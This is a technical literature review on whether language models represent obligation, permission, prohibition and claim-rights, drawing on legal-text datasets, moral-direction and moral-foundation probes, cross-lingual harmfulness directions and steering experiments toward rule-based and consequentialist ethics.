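Research on legal text studies deontic concepts more directly, because its labels separate obligation from permission. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a project to convert an institution's policies into machine-readable rules, Mistral 7B (2023) classified 86.9% of rules correctly without any labelled examples. It was weaker on permissions, labelling 22 of the 75 as obligations.

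The paper attributes these errors to the ambiguity of *may* between permission and possibility. That is not convincing, because reading "Students may park here" as a statement about probability would not explain why a model calls it an obligation. A general tendency to read rule-like text as stating obligations is at least as likely a cause, and *Deontological Keyword Bias* documents a similar effect of modal words on models' judgements. The errors are evidence only about the model's answers in English, and its hidden states might separate obligation from permission better than those answers do.

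Legal text also contains many modals that impose no duty on anyone. *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation* (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This Decision shall enter into force on the date of its adoption." The study aimed to identify sentences that impose a duty on a specific person or body. It considered only sentences with *shall* or *must*, so the presence of a modal was not enough to identify them. A set of grammatical rules classified 80% of the sentences correctly, and a classifier that used the representations of LEGAL-BERT, a model trained on legal text, reached 84%.

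The second result resembles a probing result because the classifier uses features from a pretrained model. It suggests that these features capture more than the word *shall*. But the labels mark something narrower than obligation. Brandsma and colleagues count "Citizens must separate their recyclables" and exclude a following sentence that begins "This must be done by them", although both state duties. A classifier could get many of the labels right by checking whether the subject is a person or an institution. European Union law exists in all the Union's official languages, so a multilingual study would be feasible, though most of the texts would be translations.

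### One clause, two parties

LexDeMod, a collection of English-language leases, is the most useful material for testing claim-rights because each label is tied to a party. For *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to label each sentence from the point of view of one named party. For example, "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord.

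The collection has 7,092 labelled items from 23 leases. There are six labels, and four of them form two pairs:

| If one party has | the other party has | Hohfeld's terms |
|---|---|---|
| an obligation | an entitlement | duty and claim |
| no obligation | no entitlement | privilege and no-claim |

The remaining labels are permission and prohibition. *Shall* made up 44.6% of the expressions that annotators marked as the source of a norm, and it occurred with obligations, entitlements and the absence of both. Another 20.3% contained no modal verb, as in "Tenant agrees to pay the rent".

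Sancheti and colleagues then fine-tuned several models to predict the labels. The best, RoBERTa-large, got every label right for 76.7% of items. When they trained it without specifying the party, its accuracy fell to 49.5%. A large drop was inevitable, because the same sentence can have two different correct answers depending on the party.

The model's success with the party's name doesn't show that it represents a duty and its matching claim as one relation, because it could have relied on shortcuts. One is the name itself, since tenants in these leases have more obligations and fewer entitlements than landlords. The model found obligations more accurately for tenants and entitlements more accurately for landlords. Its accuracy dropped to 48.7% on employment contracts. Training on leases with the parties' names replaced by random placeholders raised that to 64.7%, though it lowered accuracy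 somewhat on rental agreements, so the original model had evidently learned facts about tenants as well as about *shall*.

The other shortcut is the wording of the norm. A version of the model that received only the party's name and the words annotators had marked, such as "shall" or "shall not be liable", got 80.7% of items right, more than the ordinary model did with the full sentence and no marking. Much of the task is therefore finding the right phrase and linking it to a party. Permissions, which leases nearly always express with *may*, were the easiest type for the fine-tuned models, but Mistral, which was not fine-tuned, often missed them in the institution's policies.

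Anyone using these sentences to study claim-rights would first need to relabel some of them. Sancheti and colleagues took their categories from the logician Georg Henrik von Wright, not from Hohfeld, and define an entitlement as a right "to have or do something". The landlord's right to receive rent is a claim, but a right to enter the flat for repairs may be a mere privilege, or even a power. Sleimi and colleagues explain that Hohfeld distinguished eight legal positions, including powers and immunities, whereas deontic logic has three. A researcher could keep only the entitlements whose sentences also state an obligation for the other party.

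Leases have one advantage over most laws for this purpose. Boer and Sileno point out that the holder of a right is often easy to identify, while the people who owe the matching duty are an open and indefinite class. For example, everyone has a duty not to damage a tenant's car. A lease usually names both sides, so annotators can label each of them.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so a fine-tuned model's success may reflect what it learned from thousands of labels. To study claim-rights, researchers would instead probe an unchanged model. They would need versions of the leases in other languages. These leases would need enough clauses in which the landlord owes the tenant something, such as the return of a deposit, that the probe could not succeed by relying on who usually pays whom.

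### Possible, impossible and inconceivable events

Language models also distinguish kinds of possibility that don't involve norms. This is relevant to deontic concepts because, on Kratzer's account, physical possibility and permission differ only in which possible worlds are considered.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate four categories of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they computed a difference-of-means direction, v, from the hidden states at the final full stop of matched sentences. Given a new pair of sentences, x₁ from the first category and x₂ from the second, the direction counted as correct if

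h(x₁)·v > h(x₂)·v

The directions came from one dataset and were tested on others whose sentences broke different constraints. For instance, the impossible events in the original dataset violated physics, while one test sentence described someone about to be born with two wings. Some test pairs used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so vocabulary alone could not separate them.

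The study covered eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction tested. In smaller models, they were less reliable and sometimes did worse. Testing only small models for obligation could likewise miss a direction that larger models have.

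The directions also reflected gradual differences in human judgement. For Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, Lepori and colleagues used three directions to predict the proportion of people who would call an event possible:

| Event | People who called it possible | Prediction from directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| staying awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| staying awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
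| staying awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Researchers report preliminary evidence that adding the directions for obligation and permission to a model's hidden states changes what it writes, so these directions may play some part in producing text.

This result is encouraging for the study of obligation because it shows that a model can represent a modal distinction as a direction even when the sentence contains no modal verb. A similar test for prohibition could compare "Someone parked in the ambulance bay" with "Someone parked in the visitors' bay" after a statement of the hospital's rules. But the study covers only English, and its categories concern whether an event is possible, not whether it is permitted, and parking in the ambulance bay is possible even when the rules forbid it.

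The directions are also a new confound for probes of deontic concepts. People mostly obey rules, so forbidden acts tend to be less probable than permitted ones, and a probe meant to detect prohibition might only detect that an event is unusual. Researchers could control for this with common violations, such as driving slightly above the speed limit, and rare acts that no rule forbids, such as walking backwards to work.

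A probe may also detect that something is wrong with a sentence without identifying what. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a 2025 model, 85 English statements that were coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or undecidable. A probe separated the coherent statements from the rest with 79% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, but the set was small and every coherent statement was an altered version of a problematic one. When asked to name the category, the model labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions. A prohibition probe trained only on forbidden and ordinary acts might pick up a similarly general signal, which could transfer well from English to Turkish even if it had nothing to do with rules. Testing the probe on sentences about impossible and contradictory events in both languages would reveal this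 mistake.

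## Probes for right, wrong and harm in several languages

Researchers comparing how models represent normative concepts in different languages have most often studied moral approval and harmfulness. Both concern what people should and should not do, so they are closer to obligation than tense or metaphor is, though neither is the same as a duty or a prohibition under a rule.

### MoralDirection

Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced one of the earliest methods, MoralDirection, in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021). They applied it to BERT, a 2018 model, using English sentences.

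The method starts from a list of verbs for acts with clearly good or bad associations. The researcher puts each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I [verb]?" and "Is it exemplary to [verb]?", and the model converts each question into a sentence embedding, one list of numbers for the whole sentence. If e(q, a) is the embedding of question q about act a, the position of the act is the average

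x(a) = (1/10) × [e(q1, a) + ... + e(q10, a)]

Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the axis u along which these positions vary most. Since the questions differ only in the verb, the largest difference between them should be how good or bad the act is. The score is

score(a) = (x(a) − x̄)·u / s

where x̄ is the average position and s scales the original verbs to lie between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good). To score any other sentence, the researcher uses its embedding in place of x(a). Unlike a probe, the method needs no labels, although the choice of verbs largely determines which axis it finds.

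Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, extended the method to Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They machine-translated the verbs and questions, computed scores with the multilingual model XLM-R (2020), and compared the scores with ratings that Schramowski and colleagues had collected online. The table gives the correlations.

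| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R as released | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| XLM-R after further training | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| A separate model for each language, after further training | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

For the first row, Hämmerl and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, but the resulting scores had almost no relation to the human ratings. The method worked only after they trained XLM-R further, in all five languages, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This further training may have created the moral axis, or it may have brought out something that averaging concealed, so the correlations don't show that ordinary training gave XLM-R a moral axis in every language.

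The lower figures for Arabic and Czech are also ambiguous. XLM-R was trained on less text in these two languages than in the other three. But the online study had no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers, so a model that accurately reflected their views could score badly if those views differed from the raters'.

Within XLM-R, the moral scores for different languages agreed well, with correlations between pairs of languages ranging from 0.78 to 0.95 and averaging 0.89. But the separate models agreed equally well, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.92 and an average of 0.90. Separate models have no common hidden-state space, so they cannot share a direction. If texts in different languages praise and condemn much the same acts, the scores should be similar whether or not a multilingual model represents approval in the same way for all of those languages.

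The type of training also affects how closely languages agree. *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), a shorter first report by the same group, used a version of XLM-R trained on pairs of translated sentences and found correlations between languages of 0.92 to 0.98. Such training pushes translations towards the same embedding, which explains some of that agreement. The later study avoided explicit pairing, though its training sets were still translations of the same English sentences.

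To find out where the method fails, Hämmerl and colleagues looked for film subtitles whose English and translated versions had very different scores. XLM-R gave "Pure poison" −0.69 but the German equivalent, *Pures Gift*, +0.65, probably because German *Gift* ("poison") is spelled like the English word "gift". It scored "Traitors like you!" at +0.72, apparently because "like you" resembles a compliment. These are among the worst cases in a large collection, so they reveal little about average performance. But the *Gift* error shows that a model can use a shared representation for words in two languages because they are spelled the same, even when their meanings differ.

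Negation is a more serious problem for the study of norms, because a method that handles it badly can't be trusted to tell a prohibition (*must not*) from an exemption (*need not*). When the researchers scored statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey of moral attitudes, they removed *not* and *never* from two of them and reversed the sign of those scores by hand. Even after this and other rewording, no model reproduced the average pattern of human answers.

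### What "Should I?" asks

MoralDirection averages the embeddings of questions such as "Should I?" and "Is it exemplary?", and so mixes duty with approval. "Should I?" is a request for advice, and the answer may be yes because the act is a duty ("Should I pay this fine?"), kind ("Should I visit my neighbour in hospital?") or just prudent ("Should I take an umbrella?"). Answering yes to "Is it exemplary?" is praise, which people usually reserve for those who do more than they have to.

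The two come apart for many ordinary acts:

| Act | Must I? | May I? | Should I? | Is it exemplary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay a parking fine | yes | yes | yes | no |
| give blood | no | yes | yes | yes |
| drink tea | no | yes | if you like | no |
| steal a bicycle | no | no | no | no |

Giving blood ranks above paying a fine on a scale of approval, but below it on a scale of how strongly a norm requires the act. Stealing is at the bottom of both scales, so MoralDirection, which measures approval, may be a reasonable guide to prohibition but is a poor one to duty. It is no guide to permission, because permitted acts range from drinking tea, which is morally neutral, to giving blood, which people approve of.

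A translation system could also change the question by choosing German *Soll ich?*, which usually asks whether somebody wants the speaker to do something, instead of *Sollte ich?*, which asks for advice. Researchers could reduce both problems by computing separate axes for "Must I?", "May I?" and "Is it good to?" in each language and checking whether the "must" axes resemble each other more than they resemble the "good" axes.

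### Moral foundations as directions

Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. If models represent these separately, a single axis from bad to good leaves out many of the distinctions the models make.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of the six foundations on OLMo-2 1B, a small 2025 model, using English text. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Each pair matched a sentence with moral content to a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Cosines near 1 between the six probe directions would mean that the model only detected moral content in general, while cosines near 0 would mean that the foundations had nothing in common.

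In a middle layer, the probe directions for different moral foundations had an average cosine of 0.26, and every pair fell between 0.19 and 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013. The moral directions are therefore mostly distinct but have something in common that the non-moral directions lack.

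In a further control, Reblitz-Richardson compared all six non-moral concepts with the same 40 neutral sentences instead of giving each concept its own matched set. Their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. A study that compared duties, permissions and prohibitions with one common set of neutral sentences could therefore find a "deontic" component that came only from sharing that set.

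The component common to the moral directions may reflect emotion rather than morality, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more emotional than their neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and describes a control that would settle the question, a matched set of emotional sentences without moral content, but did not run it.

The study also used little data. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated from handwritten examples. A perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%. All three models in the study come from one family, OLMo.

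Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions with ones from an independent set of short scenarios, five per foundation, in a larger OLMo model. Directions for the same foundation had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21 across the two datasets. Those are well above chance but lower than the average of 0.41 between different foundations within the original dataset, measured by the same method. Sampling error must account for part of this, because five scenarios are very few. Still, if directions for the same concept from two English datasets are this dissimilar, a low cosine between English and Turkish directions would be hard to interpret. A multilingual study would first need several English datasets that produce similar directions.

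The study also found a version of the between-language threshold problem within English. Probes for authority and loyalty, trained on plain statements, did little better than guessing on short narratives about dilemmas. Yet their directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs. The change in style had shifted the scores without destroying the distinction, so a failed transfer to another language could be due to a difference in style between the two sets of sentences.

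Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used more data and larger models. They collected about 200 English scenarios for each of five moral foundations and computed difference-of-means directions in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Labelled posts scored higher than comparison posts for every foundation in all seven models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so models can evidently learn these distinctions from ordinary text. The separation was modest, though, and in the weakest cases a direction may have ranked a labelled post above a comparison post only slightly more than 55% of the time. Adding the directions to the hidden states also changed the models' answers to moral questionnaires.

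Yu and colleagues compared moral violations against a baseline of breaches of social convention, following a distinction psychologists draw between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that are wrong only because of a custom or rule. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever the two have in common, including the fact that some norm forbids them. The resulting directions are therefore close to the opposite of what a study of prohibition needs. The same scenarios could serve that purpose if researchers combined moral and conventional violations and compared both with acts that comply with the norm.

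Yu and colleagues also take their results as support for the view that morality has several independent dimensions, rather than the view that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. If the harm view were true of models, a direction for harm could stand in for wrongness in general. Separate directions are weak evidence against the harm view, because stories about betrayal and contamination differ in topic, and that alone would separate them even if harm explained both judgements. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the hidden states of moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the moral foundations, with an agreement of 0.03, where 1 is perfect.

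Neither of these studies tested a direction in a second language. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists the transfer of moral steering vectors between languages as a question for future work. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that changing the language alters models' moral judgements without a corresponding change in the moral abstractions they apply, so comparing answers across languages would not be a substitute for testing the directions themselves.

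### Moral labels after translation

A multilingual test of moral or deontic directions needs labelled sentences in every language, but nearly all labelled moral text is in English. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) tested whether translation can supply labelled text in other languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated about 50,000 Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish, and the translations kept the moral foundation labels that people had given the English originals.

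Skórski first compared the two versions of each post using LaBSE, a model that produces sentence embeddings for many languages. Their average cosine similarity was 0.89, against roughly 0.30 for random pairs. Skórski then tested how well simple classifiers could recover the labels from these embeddings. On the Reddit posts, the English classifier ranked a post labelled "authority" above one without that label 80.1% of the time, and the Polish classifier did so 78.5% of the time. The gap between languages was 0.7 percentage points for care and negligible for sanctity. On Twitter, the overall gaps were between 1.0 and 1.9 points. Small gaps mean little where the English classifier was close to chance, as it was on a set of tweets from hate speech research.

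Authority had the largest gap on both sites. Skórski attributes this to cultural differences in how Polish speakers express authority, but the Polish posts are translations from English and contain little of how Polish speakers would put things themselves. It seems more likely that the translation lost some cues, such as tone or forms of address. The result matters for studies of duty because authority is the foundation closest to following rules.

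The main weakness is that no Polish speaker relabelled the posts, so the study can't detect cases where a faithful translation would strike Polish readers as morally different. It also tests sentence embeddings and classifiers, not the hidden states of a model that generates text. Deontic sentences would need a stricter standard of translation, because changing *must* to *should* weakens the duty, even though a post about a cruel landlord would still be about cruelty.

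### Harmfulness across languages

Researchers have studied harmfulness across languages more than any other normative distinction, because developers want chat models to handle dangerous requests consistently in every language. Researchers usually compute the harmfulness direction by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of sharing. Kompella and Mahajan tested Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, on 100 harmful prompts, each with a matched harmless version, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the harm directions from different Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with the English direction. A common language family cannot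 explain this, since Tamil and Malayalam belong to a different family from the other four.

The directions were most useful for this comparison in the layers where the language of the prompt was hardest to detect. A probe for the language was right 99.6% of the time near the beginning of the network, 40% in the middle and 96% at the end, compared with 17% for guessing. One would expect this if the model converts different languages into a largely common form and then back again.

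That common form works in six languages, but it may be shaped mostly by English. Harmful and harmless prompts were further apart in English, where the direction between them had a length of 37.4, than in the Indian languages, where it was 22 to 25. The model also wrote most of its reasoning in Latin script when it answered prompts in Indian languages, and its middle layers favoured English words such as "harmful".

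Recognising harm is also separate from refusing to help. In Sarvam-30B, the refusal direction was almost orthogonal to the harm direction. A model can also represent harm similarly in two languages yet refuse much less often in one of them.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and machine-translated prompts that native speakers had corrected. For three models, they compared the English direction with the direction for each African language. They call the English direction a refusal direction, though they compute it from harmful and harmless prompts. Eleven of the twelve cosines for literal translations were between −0.15 and 0.15. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

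They also measured how much of the English direction each language retains:

retained share = d(EN)·d(L) / (d(EN)·d(EN)) = cos(d(EN), d(L)) × |d(L)| / |d(EN)|

The retained share was 27% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% in every other case. It is lower than the cosine whenever the other language has a shorter direction. For Sarvam-30B, the same formula would give only about 53% to 60% for the Indian languages, despite a cosine of 0.90. A low retained share can therefore mean that the direction is different, that it is short, or both.

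In each of the African languages, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts differed on average, but mostly along directions unlike the English one. Dividing the retained share by the cosine shows that these directions were about 28% to 60% as long as the English one. Some of the difference between the hidden states could be noise or a mismatch in topic between the harmful and harmless prompts.

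The study also tested whether local wording matters by having native speakers rewrite the literal translations with expressions and situations familiar in their communities, while keeping the harmful intent. Directions from the literal and rewritten prompts had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996, which Oppong and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents the two as similar in meaning. But they subtracted the same harmless prompts from both sets, and Reblitz-Richardson's control shows how much similarity a common baseline can create. In Hausa and Twi, the literal versions scored higher along the English direction than the rewritten ones in all three models. In Amharic, the rewritten versions scored higher in Qwen2.5. These differences are small and uneven, but they give some reason to suspect that tests with literal translations overstate how similar the representations are across languages.

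In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) examined 23 languages in three models. They pooled prompts from ten languages with plenty of web text to find a single harm direction, then applied it to other languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese and Yoruba. For most languages, the direction ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far better than guessing.

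Harmful prompts in languages with little text had lower scores on average, so a threshold set on well-resourced languages missed many of them. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. With so few examples, recalibrating the direction pooled across languages usually worked better than computing a new one for the language. The lower scores resemble the offset between languages that can make a good probe look useless on Turkish.

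Can these results be reconciled with the low cosines for the African languages? Partly. If u is the unit vector along the English direction, the average gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in language L is

gap = d(L)·u = |d(L)| × cos(d(EN), d(L))

A small positive cosine gives a small gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough for good ranking if scores within each group vary little. The cosine of 0.14 for Twi in Qwen2.5 could therefore occur alongside accurate ranking. A negative cosine normally cannot, because harmful prompts would then score lower than harmless ones on average. For Amharic, Oppong and colleagues found cosines of −0.15 in Llama and −0.04 in Qwen2.5, which conflict with successful transfer to Amharic in models of the same families and similar size.

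Part of the conflict may come from how the direction was computed, since a direction computed from ten languages probably captures what they have in common better than one computed from English alone. Layer choice may matter for Llama, where the studies used layers 10 and 16, but hardly for Qwen2.5, where they used 15 and 16. The prompts may also contribute. The test set in Aziz and colleagues' study has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, so they can't all be matched pairs, and the direction may partly separate topics, which translation mostly preserves. But the best classifier built from these directions was also right at least 90% of the time on two other collections of prompts, which makes a pure topic effect less likely. Running both methods on the same Amharic prompts would be a simple way to test whether the conflict comes from the methods or the prompts.

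The Indian and African results together suggest that studies of duty should test languages with little training text separately and never rely on an average over all languages. A shared direction for harm in English and Hindi is good evidence that models can represent a normative distinction in the same way across distant languages, but it is weak evidence that they do so in Hausa.

### From "harmful" to "forbidden"

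It is tempting to read these results as evidence about prohibition, since most serious harms are forbidden. However, the two concepts can vary independently:

| | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | setting fire to a rival's shop | opening a better shop that bankrupts the rival |
| Harmless | walking on the grass in an empty park that bans it | walking on the grass in an empty park that allows it |

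A probe can confuse harm with prohibition and still look accurate. Suppose a test set contains 100 acts, of which 45 are harmful and forbidden, 45 are harmless and permitted, 5 are harmful but permitted, and 5 are harmless but forbidden. A perfect detector of harm would classify 90 of the 100 correctly as forbidden or permitted. With 25 acts in each category, it would get only 50 right, the same as guessing. Safety research prompt sets contain few harmful but permitted or harmless but forbidden acts, so a harm direction that transfers perfectly from English to Hindi could still fail to distinguish forbidden acts from permitted ones.

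The best test would change the rule and keep the act the same. One text could state that a park bans dogs off the lead and another that it allows them, and both could continue with Sam letting a well-behaved dog run free. The harm is the same in both, so a direction that distinguishes them must be sensitive to the rule. Researchers could then apply the direction found in English to Turkish versions of the same texts. As in a test of duty, some of the prohibitions should be welcome, such as a rule that landlords may not enter without notice.

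Harm directions may be closer to prohibition than this implies, because the labels in safety datasets describe requests that a chat model should not fulfil. The prompts in the African study, for example, come from a collection named Do-Not-Answer. "Harmful" here already means something like "forbidden for the assistant". But this prohibition covers the assistant's reply and may not apply to the user. An assistant might have to withhold a stranger's home address that the user could lawfully look up in a public register. Testing the directions on descriptions of other people's actions instead of requests would show whether they extend beyond the assistant's own rules.

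Harm is an even worse guide to claim-rights. A person can be worse off without having a claim, as Hohfeld's shrimp salad example shows. A neighbour who borrows a ladder without asking and returns it before anyone notices breaches a claim but does no harm. The labels also apply to whole prompts, not to each party as in the English leases, so a harm direction carries no information about who owes what to whom.

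## Steering models towards rules, duties and values

A probe that separated forbidden acts from permitted ones would not show whether the model uses what the probe detects. Steering experiments test this more directly. Researchers have tried to steer models towards rule-following, duty-based ethics and values such as the rule of law. The experiments on rules and duties were all in English. Those on values covered several languages, but values are less closely related to obligations than rules are. None of these experiments used separate vectors for obligation and permission.

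### Questions about rules and questions about consequences

Someone can ask whether an act is acceptable in view of a rule or in view of its effects. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, searched three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for a direction that separates the two kinds of question. Typical rule-framed questions began "Given the social rule that", followed by the rule, and consequence-framed ones began "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Both then asked whether the act was acceptable. The right answer was yes for half of the questions in each group and no for the rest, so the framing did not predict the answer.

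Shi trained one logistic probe for the framing and another for the verdict, and used the learned weights as directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a question's position along the framing direction had a correlation of 0.90 with its framing and 0.03 with its verdict. Its position along the verdict direction had a correlation of 0.02 with its framing and 0.86 with its verdict. Results were similar in Llama and Mistral, so these models do not simply represent a question about a rule as a stricter question.

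It is less clear that the framing direction represents rules. The probe correctly classified every new question built from the same templates, but only 19 of 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five, and a simple list of keywords got 24 right. Shi also trained the probe on three of the four sources of questions and tested it on the fourth. It scored between 90% and 100% on three of the sources, but 52% on the other, where both kinds of question open with the same words. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, likewise found that probes for five ethical frameworks depend partly on the wording of benchmark templates.

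For the steering experiment, Shi added the framing direction at the last token of a question and measured

log P("acceptable" or "yes") − log P("unacceptable" or "no")

The most informative items were ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the consequences lead to opposite answers. In one scenario, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and two patients, a child and a 70-year-old who was on the waiting list first. Giving the dose to the older patient is acceptable under a first-come, first-served rule, but not if the aim is to save the most years of life. Qwen answered four of the ten rule-framed questions correctly without steering and seven with steering. Its score on the consequence-framed questions stayed at eight out of ten.

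The rise from 0.40 to 0.70 therefore consists of three changed answers. If each change were as likely to be for the worse as for the better, all three would be improvements one time in eight. Shi acknowledges that the sample is small, but argues that the pattern rules out a general push towards "acceptable", which should have changed answers in both groups. This doesn't follow, because the consequence-framed questions also shifted towards "acceptable", by 2.61 on average. Shi suggests that their answers stayed the same because the model was already confident of them, but that explanation works equally well if the push was general.

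It is also somewhat unclear which way the direction pushes, because the paper gives the average shift for rule-framed questions about acceptable acts, at the same layer and strength, as +2.0 in one place and −1.1 in another. Although the direction had more than twice the effect of random ones, removing it from the hidden states made almost no selective difference to the answers. Shi concludes that the direction is enough to influence the model's judgements but that the model does not depend on it.

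The verdict direction may be the more useful of the two for studying permission, since "acceptable, given this rule" is close to "permitted by this rule". But it did not work as a general permission direction. When Shi added it, the score for acceptable acts rose by 1.1 in rule-framed questions but fell by 0.4 in consequence-framed ones.

### The competing-target test

Shi compared the framing direction with random directions. This is a weak control, because a vector can beat a random one by changing something broader than the concept it is named after. Xu and Sun designed their competing-target test to detect this. They built one vector for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. To compute each vector, they started with prompts that asked for a decision and brief reasons, then measured the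 average change in the hidden state at the end of the prompt when the request also named and defined the theory.

They then steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models gave advice on moral dilemmas. A larger model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory, giving credit for applying the theory and none for merely naming it. If Y(K, v) is the Kantian score of a reply steered with vector v, and Y(U, v) the utilitarian score, then

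specificity = ½ × {[Y(K, v_K) − Y(K, v_U)] + [Y(U, v_U) − Y(U, v_K)]}

The result is 1 if each vector produces only its own theory and 0 if the two vectors are interchangeable. The same formula works for prompting, with an instruction in place of each vector. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12 (about 0.083) would be too small to be useful. The table gives averages over 32 dilemmas that they did not use to build the vectors.

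| Model | Specificity of prompting | Specificity of steering | Identical replies from the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 33% |

Prompting for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's. Steering changed both scores in much the same way whichever vector Xu and Sun used, and the two vectors sometimes produced identical replies.

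The geometry of the vectors helps to explain this. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part, s, plus or minus a distinguishing part, d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

If the duty and welfare vectors have equal length and a cosine of c, their shared part s is orthogonal to the part d that distinguishes them, and d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The cosines were between 0.85 and 0.90, so d accounted for 5% to 8%. The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework. It also had a cosine of about 0.7 with the shared part of two vectors for economic and legal perspectives. Most of each vector therefore acted as a general instruction to reason from some perspective.

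The steering in the main experiment may have been too weak to show a difference between the vectors. They had at most half their natural length (the size of the change that the instruction itself produced), and two vectors that do almost nothing will look interchangeable. In Qwen, most of the replies that were identical under both vectors also matched the unsteered reply. Xu and Sun therefore repeated the test at one and two times the natural length. Specificity stayed at or below 0.08 in Llama and Qwen. It reached 0.14 in OLMo, but there both vectors reduced utilitarian reasoning, the Kantian one more so. The test can evidently detect specific vectors, since those for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have much less in common, reached between 0.22 and 0.28 in all three models at twice their natural length.

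The scoring is a more serious weakness. When a second model rescored some of the replies, its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 with the first model's, although the rescoring led to the same conclusion about which methods were specific.

Steering with only the distinguishing part, at its natural length, had about a tenth of the effect of prompting and did no better than steering with a random direction. At four times that length, it had 19% to 43% of the effect of prompting, while a random direction of similar size had at most 13%. Xu and Sun also replaced the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer with its state under the Kantian or the utilitarian instruction, which had almost no specific effect. Apparently the models use the hidden states of the instruction's words while they write. If they process statements of duty similarly, an experiment that changes only the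 last token of "Visitors must sign in" could miss the token that matters, which may be *must*.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) instead looked from the start for what separates deontology from utilitarianism. They steered three models from 2023 and 2024 between the two theories by altering units inside the network. However, they chose these units partly because the units' weights matched those for producing a word such as "deontology". Their main measure counted a reply as deontological if it contained "deontology" or "deontological" but not the rival terms, so an intervention that only made those words more likely would score well.

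### What this means for an obligation vector

Ethical theories are different from deontic concepts. A utilitarian believes in duties, and a Kantian considers many acts permissible, so these results are not direct evidence of how models represent obligation, but they do show how a vector for obligation could mislead.

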